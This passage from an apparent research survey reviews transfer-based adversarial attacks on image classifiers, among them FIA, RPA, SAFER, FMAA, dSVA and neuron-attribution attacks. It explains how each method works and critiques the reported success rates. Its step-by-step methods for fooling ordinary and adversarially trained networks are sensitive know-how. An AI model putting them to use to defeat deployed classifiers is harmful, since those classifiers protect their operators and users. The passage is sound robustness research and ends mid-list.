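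Chen and colleagues then used VGG-19 to alter all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and released the result as a dataset, DAmageNet. Twelve other ordinary networks misclassify more than 85% of the images, and five adversarially trained networks misclassify more than 70%. These error rates are not due to the attention loss alone, because the researchers also computed gradients on several copies of each image with scaled-down pixel values, a separate technique that greatly improves transfer.

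### Moving the map and changing the answer

When an adversarial example changes a model's heat map, the change may accompany the error without explaining it. Papers on transfer often print the original and adversarial heat maps side by side and treat the shift as an explanation.

ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks average each channel over all positions just before the output layer, so a logit's gradient is the same at every position in a channel of the last convolutional layer. It follows from the formulas of Selvaraju and colleagues that the logit, apart from a constant, equals the sum of the weighted map over all positions before Grad-CAM drops the negative values.

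If the gradients in the example are 0.5 throughout channel 1 and −0.4 throughout channel 2, the sum is 2 + 1 − 0.4 − 1.2 = 1.4. If an attack then moves the activation of 4 for ears from the top left to the bottom left, the weighted sums become 0, 1, 1.6 and −1.2. These still add up to 1.4, so the score is unchanged even though the brightest spot on the map has moved to the other half of the picture. In such a network, an attack has to lower the total, because moving the map of the last layer does no harm by itself.

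An attack can probably also change a network's answer without much effect on the map of the correct class, since Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as robust to adversarial images.

In practice, however, attempts to move the map do cause errors. Chen and colleagues' distract loss rewards only a change in the map's shape, yet it fooled the surrogate on nearly every image. Their maps cover pixels rather than the last layer, so the calculation above does not apply to them directly. A faint perturbation also cannot move a dog's ears to another part of the image. To change where the relevance lies, it has to weaken some features and create others, which also changes the score.

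A researcher calculates a convolutional network's heat map afterwards, and the network doesn't use it to make predictions, so the altered features must cause both the shift in the map and the error. Aiming at the map is useful to an attacker if it finds feature changes that transfer better than those found by aiming at the output. The 4-point gain from the suppress and distract losses is modest evidence that it does. Each of the success rates behind that gain varied by roughly 2 to 4 points between batches of 200 images, but the gain appeared on most of the targets.

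### Whether networks attend to the same regions

All of this assumes that the surrogate's map identifies regions that matter to other networks. Chen and colleagues support this assumption with three photographs whose heat maps look alike across VGG-19, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*. They compared Grad-CAM maps from four convolutional networks and two transformers and found marked differences even when the networks all gave the same answer. For a picture of a snake, the map for ResNet-18 highlights the belly, while the map for Swin, a transformer, highlights the head and tail. Selvaraju and colleagues had found signs of such differences in 2016. Untrained people who saw a sharper version of the Grad-CAM maps could tell a stronger network from a weaker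 one even when their predictions were identical.

Neither Chen nor Liu measured agreement over a large set of images, and a few pictures can illustrate either view. The two groups also used different mapping techniques, and Chen's three networks were all convolutional. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*. They replaced the area that ResNet-18's map highlighted in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random noise, then tested other networks on the masked pictures. As they masked more of the area, accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks and by less than 10% for vision transformers.

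The regions that matter for ResNet-18 seem to matter for other convolutional networks too, but much less for transformers. Alternatively, transformers may be less affected by missing patches anywhere in the image. Masking a random area of the same size would distinguish between these explanations.

Two networks can rely on different regions of an image but still use the same feature. For example, both might recognise a snake by its scales, one from those on the belly and the other from those near the head. A perturbation that disrupts scales across the whole image would then fool both.

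The gradient sign methods also change nearly every pixel, so even an attack on the surrogate's attention map alters the areas other networks use. But the surrogate's map contains little information about whether to raise or lower each pixel's value in those areas.

### Distorting the image to vary the map

Wang, He and colleagues (2023) had already noticed a related mismatch in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*. For several existing attacks, the heat map of an adversarial example on the surrogate differed from its heat map on the target. They argued that this inconsistency limits transfer. It is unclear whether the mismatch causes poor transfer or results from it, because the maps would probably differ whenever an example fools one network and not the other.

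The attack makes a single surrogate produce many different maps. At each step, it makes 20 distorted copies of the image. For each copy, it cuts the image into a 2 by 2 grid of blocks, shuffles them and rotates each one by a random angle of up to 24 degrees, filling the gaps with black. It then averages the gradients of the loss over all the copies and takes an ordinary momentum step. Shuffling breaks up the relations between parts of an object, such as a horse's legs being below its body, which changes the parts the map highlights. Inception v3 still classifies about 87% of the distorted copies correctly, so most yield a meaningful gradient.

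With a budget of 16, the method succeeded on an average of 94.1% of images when the surrogate and target were different, ordinarily trained networks. Admix, an earlier attack that blends other pictures into the image before computing gradients, succeeded on 82.9%. Against adversarially trained networks, the new method averaged 56.2% and the best earlier attack averaged 45.2%. Some of the advantage may come from the new method averaging more gradients per step than the other attacks.

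The experiment did not test whether consistent attention is the reason for this success. Liu and colleagues criticize block shuffling because it often draws the surrogate's attention to irrelevant areas outside the object. Their method, Component-Wise Transformation, leaves the blocks in place. It enlarges each of the four blocks by a random factor of up to 1.3, crops it to its original size, and then rotates only two of them, so that different copies draw attention to different parts of the object.

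This helped only slightly. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the average success rate over eight networks, including the surrogate, rose from 81.1% for block shuffling to 84.5%. If keeping attention on the object mattered a great deal, block shuffling should have done far worse. The gain was larger against ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, where success rose from 49.1% to 55.9%. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, success against ViT-B rose from 58.5% to 67.3%. Liu and colleagues would predict this, since attention differs most between architectures, but any method that makes the copies more varied might have the same effect.

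### Attacking outside the surrogate's attention

Zou and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from their masking test. If a region is unimportant to a convolutional network, it may be exactly the one that a transformer uses, so an attacker should perturb it too. They call their attack NAMEA. It uses two small transformers, ResNet-18 and Inception v3 as surrogates, and each of its ten steps has three stages:

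1. The attack picks surrogates at random and takes 16 small trial steps along the gradient of the loss for the whole image.
2. It returns to the starting image and takes another 16 trial steps, but before each one it computes the chosen surrogate's Grad-CAM map and fills the highlighted area with random noise. The gradient can then reflect only what the surrogate makes of the rest of the picture.
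3. It adds the last gradient from the second stage, restricted to the area outside the mask, to the last gradient from the first stage, and moves the image by the sign of the sum.

With a budget of 8 and I-FGSM-style steps, NAMEA succeeded on an average of 46.7% of images against nine transformer targets and 51.0% against eight convolutional ones. SMER, an earlier attack that used the same four surrogates but no masking, reached 32.6% and 38.7%. When both attacks also used momentum and random resizing, NAMEA reached 77.5% and 83.7%, and SMER reached 72.1% and 78.5%. NAMEA's lead shrank from 12–14 percentage points to about 5, so masking and random resizing seem to provide some of the same benefit.

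Zou and colleagues also removed the stages one at a time. The average success rate fell by 9.2 points without the masked gradient and by 7.4 without the ordinary gradient. A module that rescales the masked gradient contributed about 2 points, so the two gradients appear to be about equally useful on their own. This casts some doubt on the original idea of attacking attention, because if the map had found most of the features that networks share, a gradient computed after masking the highlighted area should have transferred poorly.

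Zou and colleagues tested whether NAMEA does better only because it processes two versions of the image in each round. They replaced the masking with shuffled and rotated blocks, keeping the number of versions the same, and gave SMER extra copies as well. The version with masking still did best. Masking the area outside the surrogate's attention, or using random patches of the image, also gave worse results. The location of the mask therefore matters, and hiding what the attention map highlights worked best.

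The experiment does not show that an attacker with only a convolutional surrogate could find the regions a transformer uses. NAMEA's surrogates included transformers, and the regions outside ResNet-18's attention also contain a lot of background that no network needs.

### Self-attention in vision transformers

An attention map is different from the self-attention inside a vision transformer. A researcher computes an attention map for one class, usually from gradients, whereas the transformer computes self-attention as part of processing every image.

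At each layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers, called a token, for every patch of the image. It multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, it takes the dot product of that patch's query with the key of every patch, rescales the results and turns them into weights with the softmax function. For example, rescaled results of 2, 1 and 0 for three patches give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The update is the sum of all the patches' values, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads that have their own matrices.

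The self-attention weights are always positive, add up to 1, and do not refer to any class. A patch with a large weight may contain evidence for the correct class, evidence against it, or hardly any evidence, depending on its value vector and the later layers. Liu and Zou each computed Grad-CAM maps for transformers, but these maps need not resemble the self-attention weights.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) attack these internal quantities with a method called dSVA, described in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*. Unlike the attacks above, dSVA uses a generator, a second neural network that takes a photograph and outputs an adversarial version in a single pass. They train the generator once on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, and it can then alter any number of new images without computing further gradients.

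The surrogates are two transformers that learned from ImageNet without labels. DINO learned to give matching descriptions of different views of the same image, which favours overall shape. MAE learned to fill in missing patches, which favours local texture. The generator's training minimises the cosine similarity between the surrogate's features for the original image and for the altered one:

cos( F(x) ⊙ S, F(x′) ⊙ S )

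F denotes the keys in DINO or the queries in MAE, at the second-to-last layer. S is a map of self-attention weights, and ⊙ multiplies each patch's features by that patch's entry in S. The attack computes S by averaging the class token's attention weights for each patch over the heads. The class token is an extra token that belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. Patches with large weights dominate the similarity, so the generator learns to concentrate on them. The attack also multiplies S by 100, but this doesn't change the cosine similarity because it scales both sides equally.

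For both surrogates, attacking a layer's output token worked less well than attacking the layer's best internal component, and the difference was large for MAE. Transfer tended to improve with depth and dropped only at the last layer. In convolutional surrogates, by contrast, attacks usually transfer best from a middle layer.

The table below gives average success rates in per cent with a budget of 10. The second column covers five transformers, some with convolutional parts, and MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor self-attention. All the rival attacks in the table used a vision transformer trained with labels as their surrogate. CDA trains a generator against the surrogate's output, and BIA trains one against its features.

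| Attack | Six convolutional networks | Five transformers and MLP-Mixer | Six adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 43.1 | 46.6 | 28.7 |
| BIA | 34.5 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| CDA | 84.7 | 66.5 | 61.1 |
| dSVA with DINO | 78.8 | 51.4 | 63.1 |
| dSVA with MAE | 83.4 | 49.5 | 46.3 |
| dSVA with both | 91.7 | 67.3 | 73.3 |

With both surrogates, dSVA has the highest average in every column. CDA, which attacks the output and uses only one surrogate, is a close second in the middle column and does better than dSVA against two of the transformers, Swin-B and PiT-B. With only one surrogate, dSVA does worse than CDA on both groups of ordinarily trained networks, and only its DINO version does slightly better on the adversarially trained ones. Much of dSVA's advantage over CDA therefore comes from combining two surrogates, which also helps ordinary attacks.

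The choice of features also affects transfer. When Wu, Tan and colleagues ran their own method on the transformer trained with labels, it transferred worse to every target than when they used DINO or MAE. They suggest that labels reduce an image's content to a single category, so a network trained without them keeps more features that other networks might share.

The self-attention map itself matters less. It improved transfer when the surrogate was DINO or MAE alone. When the generator trained on both, the map sometimes reduced transfer slightly, mostly against targets that were already easy to fool. When the surrogate was the transformer trained on labels, the map weakened the attack. In that network's deeper layers, the self-attention maps collapse into uniform patterns that contain little information about where the object is, so weighting the features by them steers the generator towards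 the wrong patches.

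## Ranking features by averaged gradients

An attention map has one value for each position in a layer, so an attacker cannot use it to choose which of the hundreds of channels at that position to change. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), which Wang, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives each activation its own weight. The weight is the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to that activation, averaged over many damaged copies of the image. Several later feature attacks keep this design but compute the weights differently.

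### How FIA works

The attack has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the photograph and, in each copy, set every pixel to zero with a probability of 0.3.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the activations of a middle layer.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and divide the sum by its length. The result, Δ, is the aggregate gradient.
4. Return to the undamaged photograph and take ten MI-FGSM steps that lower the weighted sum of the features, L(x′) = Σ Δ ⊙ F(x′).

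Here ⊙ multiplies each activation by its weight, and the sum runs over the whole layer. Lowering L reduces the activations with positive weights and increases those with negative weights. The weights stay the same for all ten steps.

In the earlier example, three features had the values 4, 2 and 3, and the logit for "beagle" was 2f₁ − f₂. Suppose the surrogate's later layers also respond to f₃, but in a direction that depends on which pixels the mask leaves in place. Three masked copies give the gradients (2, −1, 1.5), (2, −1, −1.5) and (2, −1, 0). Their average is (2, −1, 0), so the unstable third feature gets zero weight. An attacker with only the first gradient would use part of the perturbation budget to lower f₃, which has no effect on a target that uses only f₁ and f₂.

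The averaged weights match the original logit, so FIA lowers f₁, raises f₂ and leaves f₃ alone, whereas NRDM would reward any large change.

Random variation rarely cancels this exactly. If a weight varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 30 independent copies will still typically be off by about 0.27. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that more copies generally improved transfer, but the improvement gradually levelled off.

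### Results against ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA on 1,000 images with a budget of 16 and ten steps. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, FIA succeeded on 70.4% of images, compared with 42.6% for NRDM, 33.1% for momentum alone and 29.6% for FDA. The strongest of the tested attacks on the output, which resizes the image at random and passes any perturbation over a pixel's budget to neighbouring pixels, reached 61.8%.

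FIA transferred better than NRDM, which uses the plain feature distance, from every surrogate. Averaged over six other ordinary networks, its success rate was 74% for images made on Inception v3, 74% for Inception-ResNet-v2, 87% for ResNet-152 and 96% for VGG-16. These averages are 17 to 30 percentage points higher than NRDM's. FIA was sometimes weaker against the surrogate itself. On Inception-ResNet-v2 it succeeded on 89.2% of images, compared with 99.3% for momentum alone, which is consistent with the idea that FIA transfers better because it fits the surrogate less closely.

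Adversarially trained networks were harder to fool. The hardest was a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FIA fooled it on 23.5% of images, while an output attack that uses resized and shifted versions of the image fooled it on 30.4%. FIA did better than the same output attack against an adversarially trained version of Inception v3, fooling it on 54.5% of images compared with 40.7%.

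The two approaches can also be combined. Adding the resizing, shifting and neighbouring-pixel techniques to FIA raised its success against the hardest network from 23.5% to 50.9%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, however, the combination reached only 67.0% against the same network, compared with 70.8% for FIA alone.

### What the averaging contributes

To find out where the gain comes from, Wang, Guo and colleagues ran the attack with three objectives. The first was the unweighted sum of the absolute changes in the features. The second weighted the changes by the raw gradient from the clean image, and the third by the aggregate gradient. The third did best by a large margin in every case.

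The comparison between the second and third objectives is more informative, because the raw-gradient attack starts out as an ordinary attack on the logit. By the chain rule, the gradient of Σ Δ ⊙ F(x′) with respect to the pixels equals the gradient of the logit when x′ is the clean image and Δ is the raw gradient. The raw-gradient attack therefore takes the same first step as the logit attack, and later steps differ only because the weights stay fixed while the image changes. Both objectives attack the same layer, so the large improvement from the second to the third must come from the averaging.

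It is less clear whether the averaging has to happen at a middle layer. An attacker could instead average the pixel gradients of the loss over the same 30 masked copies, much as block shuffling does over distorted copies. This control is not among the three objectives.

Masking rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best against ordinary networks, and about 0.1 worked best against adversarially trained ones. The attack's success rate dropped sharply at a masking rate of 0.5, which Wang, Guo and colleagues attribute to the loss of important structure in the image. For their main results, they used 0.3 against ordinary networks and 0.1 against adversarially trained ones. A real attacker may not know which kind the target is, so some of the reported success rates are probably a little higher than that attacker would achieve.

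### Whether unstable features are specific to one network

Wang, Guo and colleagues explain their results by assuming that masking preserves the object's shape and general texture but changes fine details. The gradients of the object's features should then stay stable, while those of the "noisy" features specific to the surrogate should fluctuate and cancel out when averaged. As evidence, they report that the aggregate gradient looks cleaner than the raw one, concentrates on the object and transfers better. They did not check whether the features that cancel out in one network are missing from others.

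Instability under masking may be a poor measure of how many networks rely on a pattern. According to the theory of non-robust features, many networks may share a brittle pattern, such as the grain in a beagle's fur. Deleting 30% of the pixels destroys the grain for every network that has learned to use it.

However, FIA may keep such patterns, because it averages gradients rather than activations. Suppose f₃ responds to the grain and the later layers always add 1.5f₃ to the logit. Masking destroys the grain, so f₃ falls to zero in every copy. The gradient with respect to f₃ is still 1.5 each time, so the aggregate gradient is (2, −1, 1.5) and FIA attacks the grain at full strength. A feature loses its weight only if masking changes how the later layers use it, for instance by switching off neurons that pass it on.

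This makes FIA more compatible with shared non-robust features than its explanation suggests. It also means averaging cannot remove every peculiarity of the surrogate. If only the surrogate had learned to use the grain, the grain's gradient would be just as stable, and FIA would waste part of its perturbation budget on it.

The best masking rates do not fit the original explanation very well either. Adversarially trained networks seem to rely more on the visible object, so if masking isolates object features, heavier masking should work better against them. Instead, the best rate for them was lower. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because heavier masking also has other effects, such as adding noise to the copies.

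### Masking patches instead of pixels

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can still detect most of a detail when some of its pixels are missing. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch*, argue that single-pixel masks therefore filter out details of the surrogate poorly, and that the missing pixels add noise. Their Random Patch Attack (RPA) divides the image into square patches and multiplies a random selection of them by factors between 0 and 1. The patch width alternates between 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels from one copy of the image to the next. The remaining steps are the same as in FIA.

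RPA's success rate beat the best result of any other attack by an average of 2.9 percentage points against ordinary convolutional networks, 4.7 against adversarially trained ones and 4.6 against vision transformers. The largest gain against an ordinary network was 8.3 points, in transfer from ResNet-152 to Inception-ResNet-v2. But Zhang, Tan and colleagues averaged 60 copies for RPA and 30 for FIA, so the patches may not explain all of the improvement.

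Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, later ran both attacks with 30 copies. Averaged over seven targets, RPA still led FIA by about 2 to 4 points with each of three surrogate models, but by only 0.3 points with VGG-16. The patches seem to help a little even when both attacks use the same number of copies.

Square patches don't follow the content of the picture, so one patch may contain part of a dog's ear and part of the lawn behind it. *SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025) uses irregular patches that tend to follow the outlines of objects. It assigns each pixel to the nearest patch centre, measuring distance in both position and colour. One setting controls the size of the patches, and another controls how much position counts relative to colour. Very high values of the second give square patches. SMP-Attack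 varies both the size and the shape of its patches from copy to copy, whereas RPA varies only the size.

SMP-Attack also changes which layer it attacks. For most surrogates, it attacks the first layer in the first of its ten steps and the usual middle layer in the other nine. Yang and colleagues found that attacking the first layer for two steps worked less well, as did ending with a step or two at a deep layer. They also found that adding the first-layer step to FIA, RPA and two other feature attacks made all four transfer better, so some of SMP-Attack's lead must come from that step and not from its patches.

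The table gives success rates in per cent from Yang and colleagues' comparison, averaged over ordinary and adversarially trained convolutional networks. The averages exclude the surrogate.

| Surrogate | FIA | RPA | SMP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| VGG-19 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 95.7 |
| Inception v3 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 68.2 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FIA averaged 41.2% against 11 vision transformers, RPA averaged 48.8% and SMP-Attack averaged 52.6%. SMP-Attack's lead over RPA came entirely from the ordinarily trained transformers. Against the three adversarially trained ones, it did 0.6 to 1.9 points worse than RPA. If irregular patches worked by isolating the object better, one might have expected SMP-Attack to beat RPA on these three as well.

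### The criticism from image frequencies

Luo and colleagues object to how these attacks alter images when computing feature weights. One can describe a photograph as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies, which vary slowly across the picture, carry most of its overall content, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. They argue that masking and scaling mainly alter the low frequencies, although earlier studies found that convolutional networks depend heavily on high frequencies. In their view, the averaged gradient therefore neglects features that many networks use.

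Luo and colleagues want the attack to include fine details because networks rely on them. The reasoning behind FIA is nearly the opposite. Wang, Guo and colleagues want the attack to avoid fine details because they expect these to differ between networks.

The description of masking is doubtful for FIA, however. If each pixel survives with probability 0.7, one can write the masked image as

x ⊙ M = 0.7x + x ⊙ (M − 0.7)

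where M is 1 for the surviving pixels and 0 for the rest. The first term is a faded copy of the photograph. The second is noise that averages zero and varies independently from pixel to pixel, and it accounts for 30% of the masked image's total energy (the sum of its squared pixel values). Such noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. A photograph has most of its energy in the low frequencies, so the noise is strongest relative to the picture in the high ones. Single-pixel masking therefore already damages fine detail the most. Zhang, Tan and colleagues complained about just this noise. The criticism fits RPA better, since larger patches shift more of the damage to lower frequencies.

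To support their argument, Luo and colleagues computed FIA-style weights from copies with random noise only in the high frequencies. The resulting attack transferred better than momentum alone, and transfer improved as the noise covered a wider range of frequencies. The experiment did not include FIA, so it shows that such copies can produce useful weights, but not that these weights are better than those from masking.

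The SAFER attack combines two distortions. BlockMix cuts the image into a grid of 5 by 5 blocks, and each block has a 0.1 probability of being replaced by one from an image of another class. Self-Mix then converts the image into its frequencies, adds a weakened copy of this frequency map rotated by up to 45 degrees, and converts the result back into pixels. The rest of the attack is the same as in FIA.

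With 30 copies for every attack and a budget of 16, Luo and colleagues obtained the following success rates in per cent, averaged over four ordinary and three adversarially trained targets:

| Surrogate | FIA | RPA | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 59.7 | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| Inception v4 | 54.1 | 58.1 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| VGG-16 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 94.5 |

SAFER also did better against five vision transformers, averaging 51.0% from Inception v3, compared with 42.2% for FIA and 44.6% for RPA.

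The frequency argument has less support when the two distortions are tested separately. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Self-Mix alone averaged 60.8% over the same seven targets, against 59.7% for FIA. BlockMix alone averaged 48.6%, and the two together 66.1%. Disturbing the frequencies directly worked about as well as deleting pixels, and the improvement over FIA came from adding a second, very different distortion.

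Masking pixels or patches, adding high-frequency noise and mixing in pieces of unrelated pictures all give feature weights that produce more transferable attacks than a momentum attack on the model's output. These distortions have little in common except that each makes the surrogate recognise the object from a somewhat different image. Averaging over varied copies may therefore matter more than choosing a distortion to preserve particular features.

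### Updating the weights during the attack

FIA computes its weights from the original photograph and never updates them. Suppose the attack has lowered f₁ to zero, and the surrogate now recognises the beagle by f₃, whose gradient has risen from 0 to 2. Because the weights are still (2, −1, 0), FIA continues to push f₁ down and does nothing to lower f₃.

He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, re-estimate the weights before every step. Their method, FMAA, makes 30 new masked copies of the current adversarial image, averages the gradients and adds the result to the earlier weights:

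βₜ₊₁ = λ · βₜ + Gₜ / ‖Gₜ‖₁

G is the new averaged gradient, and β replaces FIA's Δ. The formula has the same form as momentum in MI-FGSM, but it accumulates feature weights instead of pixel gradients. FMAA uses both kinds of momentum. The masking rate is 0.4 for the first step and 0.1 for the others.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FMAA's success rate averaged 84.5% over eight other ordinary networks, compared with 74.5% for FIA. Against ResNet-50, the rates were 83.2% and 73.9%. Against five adversarially trained networks, FMAA's gain over FIA was 6.7 points with Inception v3 as the surrogate, 18.9 with Inception-ResNet-v2, 4.4 with ResNet-152 and 2.2 with VGG-16. As with FIA's other successors, the gain was smallest with VGG-16, where FIA's success rates were already high.

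He and colleagues attribute the gain to updating the weights as the image changes. Their results for different values of λ suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The attack transferred less well when they set λ to zero, which leaves only the newest estimate, than when they accumulated estimates. The best values were between 1.0 and 1.5. They chose 1.1, so each earlier estimate grows by 10% at every step. By the tenth step, the estimate from the clean photograph counts 2.4 times as much as the newest one.

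One reason may be that FMAA's average uses 300 masked copies in total, while FIA's uses 30. The levelling-off that Wang, Guo and colleagues saw makes this less likely, but they tested at most 40 copies, all of the same clean photograph. FMAA also attacks an earlier layer of Inception v3 than the one they chose for FIA. A fair test of the updates would run FIA with 300 copies at FMAA's layer.

*Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the theoretical claim that existing feature attacks, despite taking many steps in the pixels, have essentially the same effect as a single step in the features along the direction of importance. FIA's objective helps explain why. It is a sum of features with fixed weights, so its gradient with respect to the features is Δ at every step. The pixel changes differ from step to step, but each is chosen to move the features in the same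 direction, −Δ. The argument does not apply to FMAA in the same way, because FMAA's direction changes as its weights do.

P2FA perturbs the features directly several times, guided by their importance, and then inverts them by searching for pixels that produce the perturbed features. Several steps with the same importance weights would add up to one longer step, so the method presumably benefits from importance scores that change between steps. The inversion is essential for transfer because direct changes to activations rarely carry over to another network, as Gupta and colleagues showed. It also limits the attack, since many combinations of features have no corresponding image within the perturbation budget. In those cases, the attack can only produce an image whose features come close.

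### Separating the surrogate's features from shared ones

Masking is an indirect way to find out which features are specific to the surrogate. An ordinary attack can also help identify them, because it tends to overfit to the surrogate. *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this overfitting in a method called BFA. According to Wang, Ge and colleagues, BFA computes its weights from the intermediate images that an iterated attack produces before it reaches the final adversarial example. This is meant to give less weight to features that matter mainly to the surrogate and more to those that other networks share. BFA also changes FIA's objective to treat features that support the correct class differently from those that count against it.

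BFA resembles the method of Li, Guo and Chen, which also uses information from every step of a standard attack. They fitted weights to the changes in the loss, while BFA computes new gradients from the intermediate images. Both methods rely on the standard attack for information about transfer, although that attack runs only on the surrogate. A feature can become less important to the surrogate during the attack just because the attack has already suppressed it, whether or not other networks use it.

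The results depend strongly on the surrogate. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, BFA averaged 68.1% with Inception v3 as the surrogate, almost the same as SMP-Attack and well above FIA's 58.7%. With ResNet-50 it averaged 66.3%, about 12 points below FIA, and with VGG-19 it was 4.5 points below FIA. In the later benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, BFA is instead far ahead of FIA with ResNet-50, so differences in implementation or settings can outweigh the differences between the methods.

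## Attributing the decision to single neurons

FIA and its successors weight each activation by a gradient, which measures how the logit would respond to a small change in the activation. This can differ greatly from the activation's total contribution. Suppose a neuron has the value y = 4 and the later layers compute F(y) = min(y, 1). The output is 1 and would be 0 without the neuron, so the neuron contributes all of it. But the gradient at y = 4 is 0 because the neuron is saturated, meaning that raising y beyond 1 no longer increases the output.

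The remedy is to average the gradient from 0 to 4. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 4, so its average is 1/4. Multiplying this average by the distance, 4, gives the correct contribution of 1.

Zhang and colleagues built their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) on this remedy and criticise FIA for lacking it. They object to using the gradient at the original image, whereas FIA averages gradients over masked copies. But masking may not help much. If deleting 30% of the pixels lowers y from 4 to 2.8, the neuron is still saturated in every copy, and FIA gives it no weight.

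### Integrated gradients and completeness

The remedy comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who applied it to pixels and called the result integrated gradients. Their method compares an image x with a baseline b, an input without information to which the network gives a score near zero. For photographs this is usually a black image. On the straight path from b to x, the picture then simply brightens from black to its normal values. The attribution of pixel i is

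IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far and the integral is the average gradient along the path. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations give a good estimate.

The attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(b). This property, called completeness, holds because the gradients account for every small change in the score along the path from b to x.

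Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. For the score min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the entire score of 1 to x₁. Another method, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the two inputs could change, assigns 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

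Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that only methods based on paths from baseline to input satisfy completeness and three other reasonable requirements. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the argument fails. It relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost, whereas a network's score can fall when a pixel brightens. Lundstrom and colleagues proved a version of the claim by also requiring that no pixel receive a negative attribution if moving the pixels towards their final values never lowers the score. The only methods that meet all the requirements follow paths on which no pixel reverses direction, or average over such paths.

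The baseline also causes problems. If it is black, any black pixel in the photograph has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, even when the photograph shows a blackbird. The path from the baseline to the input can also be changed. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), paths other than the straight one still meet all the usual requirements except possibly symmetry, the rule that two inputs with the same role and the same values get equal credit.

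### From pixels to neurons

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to neurons inside the network. By the chain rule, each pixel influences the score through the neurons of any given layer, so one can add up the part that passes through neuron j:

A_j = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y_j) · (∂y_j/∂xᵢ) dα

Here y_j is the neuron's activation. Completeness still holds, so the attributions of all the neurons in any one layer also add up to F(x) − F(b).

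*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) gives a simpler interpretation of the formula. The sum of (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂y_j/∂xᵢ over the pixels is the rate at which the activation changes as the picture brightens. One can therefore divide the path into short segments, multiply the change in activation on each by the output's gradient with respect to that activation, and add the results.

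It is not clear that this method describes real neurons better than a plain gradient does. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off single filters in an ImageNet network and compared the fall in the logit with each filter's score. The correlation was 0.79 for their method and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They point out that switching off one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient, which favours the simpler score. In a second test, they trained small classifiers on filters that each method had picked as important. With five filters, accuracy averaged 68.9% for their method and 56.9% for gradient times activation, but with 20 filters the gap shrank to 3.4 points.

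Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the neurons in a digit classifier to their baseline values and checked how well the attribution scores predicted the effect. The average error in the first layer was 457.9 for the exact attribution and 457.3 for the plain gradient times the change in activation. They warn that the two errors may not be this close in other networks, where saturation can be worse.

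### The Neuron Attribution-based Attack

To estimate the attribution of a neuron, Zhang and colleagues replace the integral with n points on the path, xₘ = b + (m/n)(x − b):

A_j ≈ (1/n) Σₘ Gₘ · Rₘ

Gₘ is the gradient of the output with respect to y_j at the point xₘ and depends on the layers after the neuron. Rₘ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂y_j/∂xᵢ is the rate of change of y_j at the same point and depends on the layers before it.

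Mainly to save computation, they then assume that G and R have zero covariance along the path. The average of the products then equals the product of the averages. The average of R is just the total change in the neuron's activation between the black image and the photograph, which leaves

A_j ≈ ( y_j(x) − y_j(b) ) · (1/n) Σₘ Gₘ

or the change in activation times the averaged gradient. They call the second factor "integrated attention", though it is neither an attention map nor self-attention.

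The assumption drops the covariance between G and R. If the path has two points, where G is 1 and then 3, and R is 2 and then 4, the products are 2 and 12, with a mean of 7. The means of G and R are 2 and 3, and their product is 6, which differs from 7 by the covariance, 1.

The attack itself goes as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the photograph, from almost black to full brightness.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the output with respect to the activations of a middle layer, and average the 30 gradients.
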